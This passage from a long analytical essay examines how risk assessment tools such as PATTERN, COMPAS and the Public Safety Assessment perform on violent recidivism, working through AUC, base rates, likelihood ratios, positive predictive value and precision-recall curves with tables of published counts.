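| Women, violent: base rate | 2.0% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Women, violent: AUC | .760 | .751 | .745 |
| Men, general: base rate | 28.5% | 39.8% | 46.8% |
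| Men, general: AUC | .750 | .767 | .775 |

The men's base rate for violence more than doubled, while the AUC hardly changed. The AUC of the men's general scale rose more. The National Institute of Justice notes that its researchers built PATTERN to predict three-year outcomes, and that it would probably do better over shorter periods if they rebuilt it for those periods.

A different population can change the AUC more. In the 2024 report, restricting the analysis to people legally eligible for the extra time credits lowered the three-year AUC of the violent scale from .770 to .752 for men and from .745 to .730 for women, with the same tool, outcome and follow-up. One likely reason is that the law excludes people convicted of certain serious offenses, which leaves a group whose members are more alike and so harder to rank.

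The racial and ethnic groups in the report differ even more. The AUCs in this table are based on the four risk levels, so the comparable AUC for all men is .743.

| Men | Base rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Area from four levels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asian | 8.8% | 66.7% | 20.3% | .79 |
| White | 13.0% | 72.0% | 28.9% | .77 |
| Hispanic | 15.2% | 69.1% | 32.2% | .73 |
| Black | 24.8% | 81.4% | 47.5% | .71 |
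| Native American | 27.5% | 90.0% | 67.1% | .66 |

Some of the variation comes from the use of levels. More than half of the Native American men were at the high level, which lowers their AUC because the levels don't rank men within the same level. The AUC for Asian men is imprecise because it is based on only 51 violent rearrests.

The table also fits a pattern that Singh describes. If a tool separates violent from non-violent people reasonably well, its sensitivity and false positive rate both tend to rise with the base rate. Groups with more violent rearrests usually have more of the risk factors that add points, such as long criminal records. These raise scores throughout the group, so larger shares of both the people who are rearrested and those who are not score above the cutoff.

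Singh adds that there is no exact formula for this, and the PATTERN data include a counterexample. When the follow-up for men grows from one year to three, the base rate rises but sensitivity and the false positive rate both fall. The men first arrested in the second or third year were less likely to be flagged than those arrested in the first, so adding them to the positives lowers sensitivity. They were still more likely to be flagged than men never arrested for violence, so removing them from the negatives lowers the false positive rate.

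This effect is easily confused with the base rate's arithmetic role as a weight in the overall error rate. The overall error rate is 28.8% for white men and 51.4% for Native American men. If white men kept their miss rate and false positive rate but had the higher base rate of Native American men, their overall error rate would be 28.7%, so the change in weights explains essentially none of the difference. Almost all of it arises because, among men without a violent rearrest, 67% of the Native American men scored above the cutoff, compared with 29% of the white men. Someone who took the miss rate and false positive rate from one group and adjusted only for the base rate would get the other group's overall error rate badly wrong.

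### Where "strong" and "excellent" come from

Reports on risk tools often attach a word to the AUC. Desmarais and Singh (2013), in *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings*, reviewed 53 American studies and used these bands:

| Label | AUC | Cohen's *d* | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poor | below .55 | below .20 | below .10 |
| Fair | .55–.63 | .20–.49 | .10–.23 |
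| Good | .64–.71 | .50–.79 | .24–.36 |
| Excellent | .71 and above | above .80 | .37 and above |

Cohen's *d* is the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By a convention in psychology, a *d* of 0.8 is large. Desmarais and Singh converted that value to an AUC using the table of equivalent values in *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies* (Rice and Harris, 2005).

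The conversion relies on a simple model. Suppose the negatives' scores form a bell curve and the positives' scores form another with the same spread, shifted to the right by *d* standard deviations. In this two-bell-curve model, the difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative also follows a bell curve, with a mean of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

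AUC = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A *d* of 0.8 gives an AUC of .714, the lowest value the National Institute of Justice calls strong. A *d* of 0.5 gives .638, close to the .639 it uses for moderate. So "strong" means that the gap between the two groups' average scores would count as large in psychology. The .714 threshold does not reflect a judgment about how many mistakes a prison or court should accept.

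Rice and Harris favored the AUC over other measures for forensic work, but they also urged people to report numbers rather than verbal labels. In a guide published online a month before the report with Desmarais, Singh warned that these benchmarks were never meant for judging predictive models. The report also left out tools designed specifically to predict violence, so Desmarais and Singh were applying the labels to tools for general recidivism, which is much more common than violent recidivism.

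The labels for AUC and correlation can also conflict when the outcome is rare. A *d* of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of .37 only if the two groups are equal in size. At the women's base rate of 5.5%, the same *d*, with the same AUC of .714, corresponds to a correlation of about .18. The same scores would then be "excellent" by AUC and "fair" by correlation. McGrath and Meyer explain in *When Effect Sizes Disagree* that *d* and the correlation respond differently to the base rate, so the choice between them can change the conclusion. Their table, reproduced by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, raises the threshold for a large *d* from 0.80 for equal groups to 1.84 when one group makes up 5% of the total, which keeps the correlation at .37. Under the two-bell-curve model, a *d* of 1.84 corresponds to an AUC of about .90.

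A label of "excellent" therefore depends on a choice of scale that readers rarely see, though this doesn't make the correlation a better measure.

A label based on the AUC, such as "strong", also can't show what share of flags are right. In the PATTERN data, 32% of the flagged men had a violent rearrest. With ten times as many negatives, that share would fall to 4.5%, but the AUC and its label would stay the same. The women's scale is also labeled "strong", and 18% of its flags were right. Moving the cutoff would change the share too, but not the AUC of the point scores.

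### How well two bell curves describe PATTERN

If the two-bell-curve model is right, the AUC fixes the whole ROC curve, because both depend only on *d*. A reader could then calculate the sensitivity from the AUC and the false positive rate. The PATTERN counts provide a test of the model. An AUC of .770 implies a *d* of about 1.04 for men, and .745 implies about 0.93 for women. The table shows the model's predicted sensitivity at each observed false positive rate.

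| Who gets a flag | Men: predicted | Men: actual | Women: predicted | Women: actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 60.5% | 59.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Medium and high (current) | 77.1% | 77.7% | 28.2% | 24.2% |
| Low, medium and high | 97.3% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 84.2% |

The predictions for men are never off by more than two percentage points. For women, the scale does somewhat worse at the top than the model predicts. The current cutoff identifies 69 of the 285 women with a violent rearrest, while the model predicts about 80. Some of that gap could be chance, because so few women are at the high level.

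So the model is a reasonable guide to PATTERN, especially for men, but it can't give an error rate from the AUC alone. With an AUC of .770, the miss rate could be 3% or 40%, depending on the cutoff, and the overall error rate also depends on the base rate.

### An attempt to get an error rate from PATTERN's AUC

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues nevertheless tried to work out an error rate from the AUC of .77 to .78 that the Justice Department had reported for PATTERN's violent scales, on data in which 15% of people had a violent rearrest. From these figures they concluded that the tool has an error rate of around 7.5% "in the average case". They warned that a tool could have this seemingly low error rate while missing up to half of the people who go on to be arrested for violence, since half of 15% is 7.5%.

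The warning is arithmetically sound, but the 7.5% comes from a formula that Cortes and Mohri derived to answer a different question in *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization*. They wanted to know whether software trained to make few errors would also produce good rankings. To find out, they calculated the average AUC of all possible rankings that make a given number of errors at their cutoff, treating each ranking as equally likely.

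If the numbers of misses and false positives are both known, the answer is simple:

average AUC = 1 − (miss rate + false positive rate) ÷ 2

This formula is balanced accuracy again. If only the total number of errors is known, Cortes and Mohri also average over every way of dividing that total into misses and false positives, giving more weight to divisions that more rankings could produce. With a base rate of 15% and an error rate of 7.5%, the average AUC is .768. By the simple formula, that corresponds to missing about 46% of the positives and wrongly flagging about 0.8% of the negatives. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues then use the result in reverse, inferring the error rate from the AUC.

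The calculation is correct, but it assumes that all rankings with the same errors are equally likely, which doesn't suit a risk tool. Under that assumption, the scores contain no information beyond the flag, so a flagged person with a very high score would be no more likely to be rearrested than one who had just reached the cutoff. Cortes and Mohri remark that people with very high or very low ranks might be less likely to be misclassified, but say that they could not justify assuming this in general.

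PATTERN's point scores distinguish levels of risk among men with the same flag status. Among men without a flag, 1.5% of those at minimum risk had a violent rearrest, compared with 10.3% of those at low risk. Among flagged men, the figures were 21.1% at medium risk and 38.7% at high risk. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, the two figures in each pair would be about the same. This extra information is why the men's point scores have an AUC of .770, while the flag has a balanced accuracy of .698.

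Cortes and Mohri also limit the formula to error rates no higher than the smaller group's share of cases, which here is the base rate. At that limit the average AUC is .5, so converting an AUC above .5 into an error rate always gives one below the base rate. The conversion therefore assumes that the tool makes fewer errors than flagging no one, which isn't true of either of PATTERN's violent scales. If one ignores the limit and enters the men's actual base rate and error rate, the formula gives an average AUC of about −0.31, which is impossible.

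In the two-bell-curve model, with an AUC of .775 and a base rate of 15%, the lowest possible error rate is 14.2%, barely better than the 15% from flagging no one. The cutoff that gives this rate is so high that the tool flags only about 3% of people and misses 86% of the positives. For the lowest possible error rate to be 7.5%, the AUC would have to be about .95.

PATTERN's actual error rate for men is 35.1%, because the Bureau did not choose a cutoff that minimizes errors. At a base rate of 15%, the same miss rate and false positive rate would give an overall error rate of about 36%, so the higher base rate of 18.9% in the 2024 report doesn't explain the gap.

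Even so, a tool could have roughly this AUC and an error rate of 7.5%. Suppose it ranked half of the positives above everyone else and put the remaining people in random order. A positive in the top group would outrank every negative, and any other positive would outrank a random negative half of the time, so the AUC would be .75. With the cutoff just below the top group, the tool would make no false positives and miss half of the positives, for an error rate of 7.5%. This is close to the kind of tool that the formula describes, but it would be an odd one, because it would identify half of the positives perfectly and rank the rest no better than chance.

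A tool can also have a much higher AUC and still never be more accurate than flagging no one. Suppose its top group contained all of the positives and 18% of the negatives, in random order, with everyone else ranked below them. The AUC would be .91. But negatives would slightly outnumber positives in the top group, so on average more than half of the flags would be wrong at any cutoff.

| Invented tool, 15% base rate | AUC | Lowest error rate | Positives missed at that cutoff |
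|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half of the positives on top, everyone else in random order | .75 | 7.5% | 50% |
| Two bell curves | .775 | 14.2% | 86% |
| All positives mixed with 18% of the negatives on top | .91 | 15.0% (flag no one) | 100% |

In this table, tools with a higher AUC have a higher minimum error rate. Each error rate is for the tool's best cutoff, and an agency that chose a different cutoff could have almost any error rate.

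### What survives of the criticism

The 7.5% figure should not be used to describe PATTERN. The data also do not support another statement by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, that AUCs above .75 tend to go with low error. The men's scale has an AUC of .770, and more than a third of its predictions at the current cutoff are wrong. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also suggested that PATTERN might miss up to half of violent rearrests. The actual share was lower for men, at 22%, and higher for women, at 76%.

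Their main conclusions don't depend on the formula. One is that a tool with a higher AUC can be less accurate. They show this with rankings of ten people, five of them positives. One ranking has an AUC of .88 and classifies eight people correctly at its best cutoff. Another has an AUC of .84 and classifies nine correctly. Because half the people are positives, the example also shows that AUC and accuracy can rank tools differently even when the outcome isn't rare.

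They also rightly object to a claim in the Justice Department's 2019 report on the development of PATTERN. The report called the tool "15% more predictive" than others because its AUCs were about 15% higher than the others' average. A difference in AUC is a difference in the share of pairs ranked correctly. It doesn't mean 15% fewer missed cases, mistaken flags or total errors.

The AUC also doesn't show where to put the cutoff. When the Attorney General changed the cutoffs on the general scales in 2022, the AUC of their point scores stayed the same, because the AUC is calculated without a cutoff. The Justice Department has accepted part of this. Its 2021 review, as quoted by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, acknowledges that the AUC gives no information about the accuracy of the high-risk label.

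In a 2020 report, the Department also called PATTERN racially neutral because its AUCs for different racial groups were nearly equal. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues reject that inference, and later counts for the men's violent scale support them. The AUC calculated from the four risk levels is .71 for Black men and .73 for Hispanic men, about as close as for any two groups in these data. Yet among men who had no violent rearrest, the scale flagged 47.5% of the Black men and 32.2% of the Hispanic men. Among men who had one, it missed 18.6% of the Black men and 30.9% of the Hispanic men.

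## How often a high-risk flag is right

The positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. On PATTERN's violent scales it is 32% for men and 18% for women, according to the National Institute of Justice.

PPV is easy to confuse with sensitivity because both have the number of true positives as the numerator. For men, the 5,169 true positives are 78% of those who had a violent rearrest (sensitivity) but only 32% of those who were flagged (PPV). A judge or case manager sees the flag but doesn't know the outcome, so PPV is usually more useful to them.

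### How the base rate changes what a flag means

The effect of the base rate is easiest to see with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance equals odds of 0.25.

Suppose a court uses a tool on *N* people. The tool correctly flags *N* × *b* × sensitivity of them and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × false positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by the mistaken ones gives the odds that a flag is right:

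odds after the flag = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [sensitivity ÷ false positive rate]

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, where the first bracket is the base odds and the second is the likelihood ratio. The PPV is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

For men in the PATTERN data, the base odds are 0.234 and the likelihood ratio is 2.04. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.477, so a high-risk flag is right 32% of the time (0.477 ÷ 1.477). For women, the base odds are 0.058 and the likelihood ratio is 3.69, so a flag is right 18% of the time. A flag on the women's scale is stronger evidence than one on the men's, but it is right less often because the base odds for women are only a quarter as high.

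This example uses an invented tool to isolate the effect of the base rate. The tool has an AUC of .77 and a cutoff that catches half of the positives. Under the two-bell-curve model, it wrongly flags 14.8% of the negatives, so its likelihood ratio is 3.4. The table shows the results of using it on 10,000 people.

| Base rate | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | PPV | Overall error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
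| 50% | 2,500 | 740 | 77% | 32% |
| 19% | 950 | 1,199 | 44% | 21% |
| 5.5% | 275 | 1,399 | 16% | 17% |
| 3% | 150 | 1,436 | 9.5% | 16% |
| 1% | 50 | 1,465 | 3% | 15% |

The AUC, sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in every row. As the outcome gets rarer, the number of correct flags keeps falling, but the number of mistaken flags hardly changes once nearly everyone is a negative. The overall error rate falls by half, while the PPV falls from 77% to 3%.

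### The likelihood ratio wall

Pollanen rearranges the formula to find the likelihood ratio that a tool needs for a given PPV:

likelihood ratio ≥ [PPV ÷ (1 − PPV)] × [(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*]

| Base rate | Needed for 25% PPV | Needed for 50% PPV | Needed for 75% PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

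Pollanen calls this requirement the "Likelihood Ratio Wall". It applies to any method of prediction, from a points scale to a neural network or a judge's intuition. For a PPV of 50%, it is the same as Meehl and Rosen's condition for a clinically efficient test, so the mathematics is old. Pollanen adds the comparison with pretrial tools, which by this estimate have likelihood ratios of only about 2 to 6. At a 3% base rate, a PPV of 50% requires a ratio of about 32, more than five times the top of that range.

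The estimate of 2 to 6 is empirical, and Pollanen calculates the likelihood ratio directly for only one tool, a commercial product called COMPAS. The news organization ProPublica obtained and published its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, as part of an investigation. Of 4,743 people, 17.3% had a new violent arrest. COMPAS had labeled 39.6% of them high-risk, along with 9.2% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3 and a PPV of 47%. For other tools, Pollanen infers low ratios from their AUCs, including a median AUC of .68 for violent recidivism in a review of 19 tools.

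Local studies of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) allow a more direct check. In *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023) studied people released before trial in Fulton County, Georgia. A companion study with the same title, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2023), covers Thurston County, Washington. In both, researchers calculated PSA scores from past records, and judges had never seen those scores. The violence scale runs from 1 to 6.

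| Violence score | Fulton: people | Fulton: violent arrest | Thurston: people | Thurston: violent arrest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9,564 | 4.2% | 1,203 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 6,026 | 7.5% | 1,106 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 2,779 | 11.2% | 502 | 7.6% |
| 4 | 1,441 | 17.1% | 181 | 6.1% |
| 5 | 392 | 21.4% | 70 | 18.6% |
| 6 | 7 | 2 of 7 | 4 | 0 of 4 |
| All | 20,209 | 7.4% | 3,066 | 4.2% |

The AUC is .65 in Fulton, which is described as "fair" in the reports, and .64 in Thurston, which is described as "good". In both counties, people with higher scores generally had more violent arrests. Proponents mean this when they call the tool valid. According to the Center for Effective Public Policy's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2020), validation studies in four states found that pretrial success fell as scores rose. But a flag can meet that standard with any likelihood ratio above 1. Nearly four in five people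 with a score of 5 in Fulton, and more than four in five in Thurston, had no violent arrest while their cases were open.

Two studies from New Mexico report results for the yes/no violence flag itself. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) covers 22,387 felony cases, and a later study by Severson and colleagues covers 10,872 from two other judicial districts. The next table compares their results with those from Fulton and Thurston counties, where a score of 5 or 6 is treated as a flag. The likelihood ratios were calculated from the published counts and rates.

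| Place | Base rate | PPV | Violent arrest without a flag | Share of violent arrests flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fulton (score 5–6) | 7.4% | 21.6% | 7.1% | 6% | 3.4 |
| Thurston (score 5–6) | 4.2% | 17.6% | 3.9% | 10% | 4.9 |
| Bernalillo (official flag) | 4.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 31% | 1.9 |
| Two New Mexico districts (official flag) | about 6% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 28% | 2.4 |

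These ratios run from 1.9 to 4.9, and PATTERN's are 2.0 and 3.7, so Pollanen's range fits them well. If anything, it slightly overstates how well the official PSA flag performs. The Thurston figure is rough because it is based on only 13 arrests.

### What a stricter cutoff can achieve

A tool's likelihood ratio usually rises with its cutoff. If the Bureau of Prisons flagged only people at PATTERN's high risk level, the ratio for men would rise from 2.0 to 2.7 and the PPV from 32% to 39%. For women, the ratio would rise from 3.7 to 4.7 and the PPV from 18% to 21%.

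In the two-bell-curve model, the ratio rises without limit as the cutoff goes up, so at any base rate some cutoff will reach a PPV of 50%. But raising the cutoff also means missing more cases, and the table shows how many.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% PPV | Positives caught, AUC .70 | Positives caught, AUC .77 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 18.9% | 4.3 | 12% | 38% |
| 5% | 19 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
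| 3% | 32 | 0.002% | 0.6% |

At a 3% base rate, if half of a tool's high-risk flags had to be right, a tool with an AUC of .70 would catch about 2 in every 100,000 people who go on to have a violent arrest. Out of a million defendants, 30,000 would have a violent arrest, and the tool would flag about one person in total. If only 25% of flags had to be right, the tool would still catch only about one in 180 of the people later arrested.

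A PPV of 50% is much easier to reach for the men in the PATTERN data. With their base rate of 18.9% and an AUC of .77, the model predicts that half of the flags could be right at a cutoff that flags about 14% of men and catches 38% of the violent rearrests. That cutoff would fall within the current high-risk level. Whether a PPV of 50% is realistic therefore depends a great deal on the group and the follow-up period.

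The most extreme figures in the table shouldn't be taken literally. The cutoff behind the 2 in 100,000 is almost five standard deviations above the negatives' average score, and nobody knows whether scores still follow the bell curves that far out. A few people could have records so distinctive that their risk is far above what the model predicts. A points scale can also reach its maximum score before it reaches the required ratio. The PSA studies include too few people with the top score to settle this, only 11 in Fulton and Thurston together. More people scored 5, enough for a meaningful estimate, and about a fifth of them had a violent arrest.

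### Why recalibration does not help

When a tool's predictions don't match what happens, its developers can recalibrate it by rescaling the scores to match observed frequencies. Pollanen proves that recalibration can't improve a flag's likelihood ratio if the new scale keeps everyone in the same order.

If the new score is a strictly increasing function of the old one, it ranks people in the same order, so every old cutoff has a matching new cutoff that flags exactly the same people. The sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV are therefore the same at both cutoffs. Some recalibration methods give the same new score to people who had different old ones, which removes some of the possible cutoffs but does not add any.

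Recalibration can still be worthwhile, because an estimated 9% chance of violent arrest is more informative than the label "high risk". But it doesn't make the tool better at distinguishing defendants who will be arrested for a violent offense from those who won't.

Changing the items or their points, by contrast, can change the order in which people are ranked. This may help somewhat in Bernalillo County. Severson and Ferguson found almost no relationship between new violent arrests and the item that adds points for a current violent charge at age 20 or younger (correlation .012). They suggest studying the age items further, then revising or dropping them if appropriate. Pollanen doubts that criminal history and administrative records contain enough information for anything like a tenfold improvement, and opposes collecting more invasive data to get one.

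### Lower base rates can come with better likelihood ratios

Pollanen also calculates the PPV of COMPAS at lower base rates. With the likelihood ratio fixed at 4.3, it falls from 47% in Broward County to 18% at a base rate of 5%, 12% at 3% and 8% at 2%. The arithmetic is right, but the calculation assumes that a tool would have the same ratio in a group where violence is rarer. The men's PATTERN scale shows how far off that assumption can be, even with the same scoring rules and cutoff.

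| Men | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asian | 8.8% | 3.3 | 24% |
| White | 13.0% | 2.5 | 27% |
| Hispanic | 15.2% | 2.1 | 28% |
| Black | 24.8% | 1.7 | 36% |
| Native American | 27.5% | 1.3 | 34% |

The base rate is three times as high for Native American men as for Asian men, but the PPV is only 10 percentage points higher. The false positive rate is also lower in groups with fewer violent rearrests, so a flag in those groups is stronger evidence that a person will be rearrested for a violent offense. Applying the ratio of PPV to base rate for Native American men to Asian men would give a predicted PPV of about 11%, less than half the actual figure. The PPV for Asian men is based on only about 140 flags, but white men, with far more flags, fit the same pattern.

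A projection from a high base rate to a low one can therefore be too pessimistic. This weakens Pollanen's table of projected PPVs more than the overall argument, because the PSA studies measured PPVs directly in courts where violent arrest was uncommon. In Bernalillo County, where the base rate was 4.8%, the official flag was right 8.7% of the time, below the 18% Pollanen projects for a 5% base rate.

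### How uneven policing could lower the PPV

People who live in neighborhoods with more police may get more arrests and charges for the same behavior. Pollanen built a mathematical model of how this would affect a tool that counts the arrests and charges on a person's record and flags anyone with enough of them.

The model has two groups, one more heavily policed than the other, and makes four main assumptions. Violence is equally common in both groups. People who go on to be violent have the same number of marks in both groups. Among people who do not go on to be violent, those in the more heavily policed group have more marks. Among people in the same group with the same outcome, having one mark does not make another more likely.

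The tool therefore has the same sensitivity in both groups but a higher false positive rate in the heavily policed one, so its likelihood ratio and PPV are lower there. If the cutoff is high enough, the gap between the false positive rates also grows exponentially as the tool counts more marks. Pollanen calls the resulting limit on the PPV the "Surveillance Ceiling".

In a numerical example, the tool counts ten possible marks, this time with some correlation between them. Among people who are not violent, the average mark appears on 15% of records in the less policed group and 35% in the more policed group. The tool correctly flags 62.4% of positives in both groups, but it wrongly flags 1.1% of negatives in the less policed group and 14.8% in the more policed group. At a base rate of 3%, the PPV is 64% in the less policed group and 11% in the other.

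The direction of this effect follows from the assumptions, but its size is unrealistic. A tool that catches 62.4% of positives while flagging 1.1% of negatives has a likelihood ratio of 57, and in the two-bell-curve model its AUC would be about .97. No tool discussed here performs nearly that well. In the example, the less policed group's flag easily clears the wall, which Pollanen argues current tools can't do.

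The result also depends heavily on the assumption that heavier policing adds marks only to the records of people who aren't violent. If it added equally to everyone's records, both bell curves would move up by the same amount, and a higher cutoff for that group would restore the original error rates. Pollanen tries a version in which violent people in the heavily policed group also have more marks, and the difference in likelihood ratios shrinks only from about 13-fold to about 12-fold. But in that version the marks become only about a tenth more common among violent people, while they become more than twice as common among the others.

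Pollanen then looks for the predicted pattern in the COMPAS data. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants, and their false positive rate was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). This fits the model, but it would also fit almost any other explanation for the difference in records, because shifting a whole distribution upward usually raises the share above a high cutoff by a larger factor than it raises the average. Pollanen acknowledges that the comparison doesn't show that policing caused the difference.

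PATTERN's results for Black and white men partly agree with the model. The likelihood ratio is lower for Black men than for white men (1.7 against 2.5), but their PPV is higher (36% against 27%) because their recorded base rate is nearly twice as high. The model can't explain the difference in PPV because it assumes equal base rates. Recorded arrests may themselves reflect where the police are.

### Why 50%?

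The comparison between the required and actual likelihood ratios depends on the 50% target. Pollanen borrows this target from the legal standard of preponderance of the evidence, which means "more likely than not", but presents it as an analogy rather than a rule and considers it modest. Federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of dangerousness for pretrial detention, a standard that judges in a 1982 survey put at about 75% on average. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson weighed the benefits of detention against its drawbacks and concluded that the risk needed to justify it is well above 50%.

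One weakness of the analogy is that a standard of proof describes how sure a court must be that a claim is true, and the claim can itself be about risk. A court could be almost certain that a defendant has a 15% chance of a violent arrest. The federal statute requires a finding that no conditions of release will "reasonably assure" the safety of others, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable chance of violence. A 15% chance of a killing and a 15% chance of an arrest for carrying a gun hardly call for the same response.

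Stevenson and Mayson's approach is a better foundation for a threshold because it directly weighs the benefit of detaining someone against the harm. Pollanen's own threshold is also much lower than 50%, with the recommendation that courts not use a high-risk label to support high-confidence detention decisions when its PPV is below 20%. Reaching a PPV of 20% requires a likelihood ratio of about 8 at a base rate of 3%, and 4.75 at a base rate of 5%. A score of 5 or 6 in Fulton County would just meet this threshold, with a PPV of 21.6%, but the official flag in New Mexico would not.

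Another objection is that the base rate comes from people judges released, and the people they detained may be more dangerous. Pollanen replies that even if the true rate were 6% instead of 3%, a PPV of 50% would still require a likelihood ratio of about 16.

### The number needed to detain

Pollanen defines the "number needed to detain" as 1 ÷ PPV. With a likelihood ratio of 4, this number is 6 at a base rate of 5%, 9 at 3%, 13 at 2% and 25 at 1%. At a 3% base rate, a court that detained everyone flagged as high-risk would hold nine people for each one who would otherwise have been arrested for a violent offense. Pollanen proposes printing this number on the reports judges see, along with a statement that the flag is right about one time in nine.

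The idea comes from medicine, where the number needed to treat is 1 divided by the difference in risk with and without the treatment. Replacing that difference with the PPV assumes that detention reduces a person's risk to zero. This may be roughly true for violence in the community while the case is open, but people can also be violent in jail, and detention might only delay an offense or make a later one more likely. If detention prevented only half of the violent arrests, 18 people would have to be detained to prevent one, rather than nine. The number would be higher still if the alternative was supervised release and supervision already prevented some of the violence. But one person may commit several offenses, and some offenses never lead to an arrest, so detaining nine people might prevent more than one offense.

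Pollanen cites research by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who used differences in leniency between judges to estimate the effects of release. They found that releasing defendants who were close to the line between release and detention raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. Taken at face value, that means detaining about 200 such people to prevent one of them from committing a violent crime. The 200 can't replace the earlier figure of nine, because a tool would not necessarily have flagged these defendants. But it is based on a measured effect of detention, which has to be assumed when using 1 ÷ PPV.

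The number also doesn't apply to uses other than detention, such as PATTERN's time credits. In Bernalillo County, the PSA is meant to help set release conditions after a judge has decided to release someone. The county's original chart included the recommendation "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions", and officials removed that wording in April 2023 because it suggested detention.

### Flags that are mostly wrong but still informative

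A flag can be useful even when its PPV is below 50%. In the PATTERN data, 32% of flagged men had a violent rearrest, compared with 8% of the other men. For women, the figures were 18% and 5%. A violence prevention program with limited places would reach many more people who would otherwise have a violent rearrest by choosing from the flagged group than by choosing at random.

The relative risk, which is the rate among flagged people divided by the rate among unflagged people, can make a flag look more powerful than it is. It is similar for the two scales, at 4.2 for men and 3.9 for women, but for different reasons. The men's scale flags nearly half of all men, and a flagged man is only 1.7 times as likely to have a violent rearrest as the average man. The men's relative risk is high mostly because unflagged men have a low rate. A flagged woman is 3.2 times as likely to have a violent rearrest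 as the average woman, while an unflagged woman's risk is almost the same as the average, at 4.5% compared with 5.5%.

For the same reason, it means little that 95% of unflagged women had no violent rearrest (the negative predictive value), since 94.5% of all women had none either. The flag makes more of a difference for men. Among unflagged men, 92% had no violent rearrest, compared with 81% of all men.

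In Bernalillo County, a flag was associated with roughly double the rate of violent arrest, up from 4.0% to 8.7%. The flag was less informative for Black defendants. Its AUC for them was .53, with a 99% confidence interval from .47 to .59, so Severson and Ferguson couldn't rule out that it did no better than chance.

Pollanen limits the argument to decisions like preventive detention and says it doesn't rule out using predictions for measures that don't take away people's liberty. Offering someone counseling or help finding work does little harm if they were never going to be violent. Supervision can mean frequent check-ins and other restrictions, but it is still much less severe than jail.

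For such uses, the number of missed cases may matter more than the PPV. If Bernalillo County gave extra supervision only to people with the violence flag, about 11 of every 12 people supervised would have had no violent arrest anyway, and about 70% of the violent arrests would involve people who weren't supervised. In Fulton County, 57% of violent arrests were of people with a score of 1 or 2, because so many people had those scores. A county could supervise more of the people who would be arrested for violence by lowering the cutoff, but the PPV would fall further. Neither the PPV nor the number of missed cases measures whether the supervision prevents violence.

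## Whether precision–recall curves suit rare outcomes better

Like a ROC curve, a precision–recall curve has one point for each cutoff. It plots a tool's sensitivity (recall) on the horizontal axis and its PPV (precision) on the vertical axis. A perfect tool would reach the top right corner, where it flags every positive and nobody else.

Many researchers recommend the precision–recall curve for rare outcomes because, unlike the ROC curve, it changes with the base rate. Some also replace the AUC with the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Looking at the curve is much better justified than relying on the AUPRC.

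### The curve for PATTERN

| Who gets a flag | Men: sensitivity | Men: PPV | Women: sensitivity | Women: PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 59% | 39% | 4% | 21% |
| Medium and high (current) | 78% | 32% | 24% | 18% |
| Low, medium and high | 99% | 22% | 84% | 9% |
| Everyone | 100% | 18.9% | 100% | 5.5% |

The bottom row shows the floor, which is the result expected from random scores. The people flagged at any cutoff would be a random sample, so the PPV would equal the base rate. The precision–recall curve would therefore be a flat line at the base rate, and the AUPRC would equal the base rate too. The AUC of a random score, by contrast, is always .5.

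An analyst can join the points on a ROC plot with straight lines. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, explain why this doesn't work on a precision-recall plot. Suppose the Bureau lowered the women's cutoff far enough to catch half of the violent rearrests at the low level. If women at that level were in random order, the Bureau would also flag half of the others there, and the PPV would be about 10%. A straight line between the plotted points on either side would put the PPV at 13%.

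With the correct method, the four risk levels give an AUPRC of .35 for men and .12 for women. Joining the points with straight lines would raise the women's figure to .14. The error can be far larger when the points are far apart. In an example by Davis and Goadrich with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, straight lines give an area of .50, while the correct area is .031.

### Why areas from different groups are not comparable

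The men's scale has a much higher AUPRC than the women's (.35 against .12), but it also has a higher floor (.19 against .055). Subtracting the floor from the AUPRC makes the men's scale look better (.16 against .07), while dividing the AUPRC by the floor makes the women's scale look better (2.2 against 1.9).

Neither correction removes the effect of the base rate, even for a single scale. If there were ten times as many men without a violent rearrest, with the same mix of scores, the AUC from the four levels would stay at .743, but the AUPRC would fall from .35 to .05. Its distance above the floor would shrink from .16 to .03, while its ratio to the floor would rise from 1.9 to 2.3.

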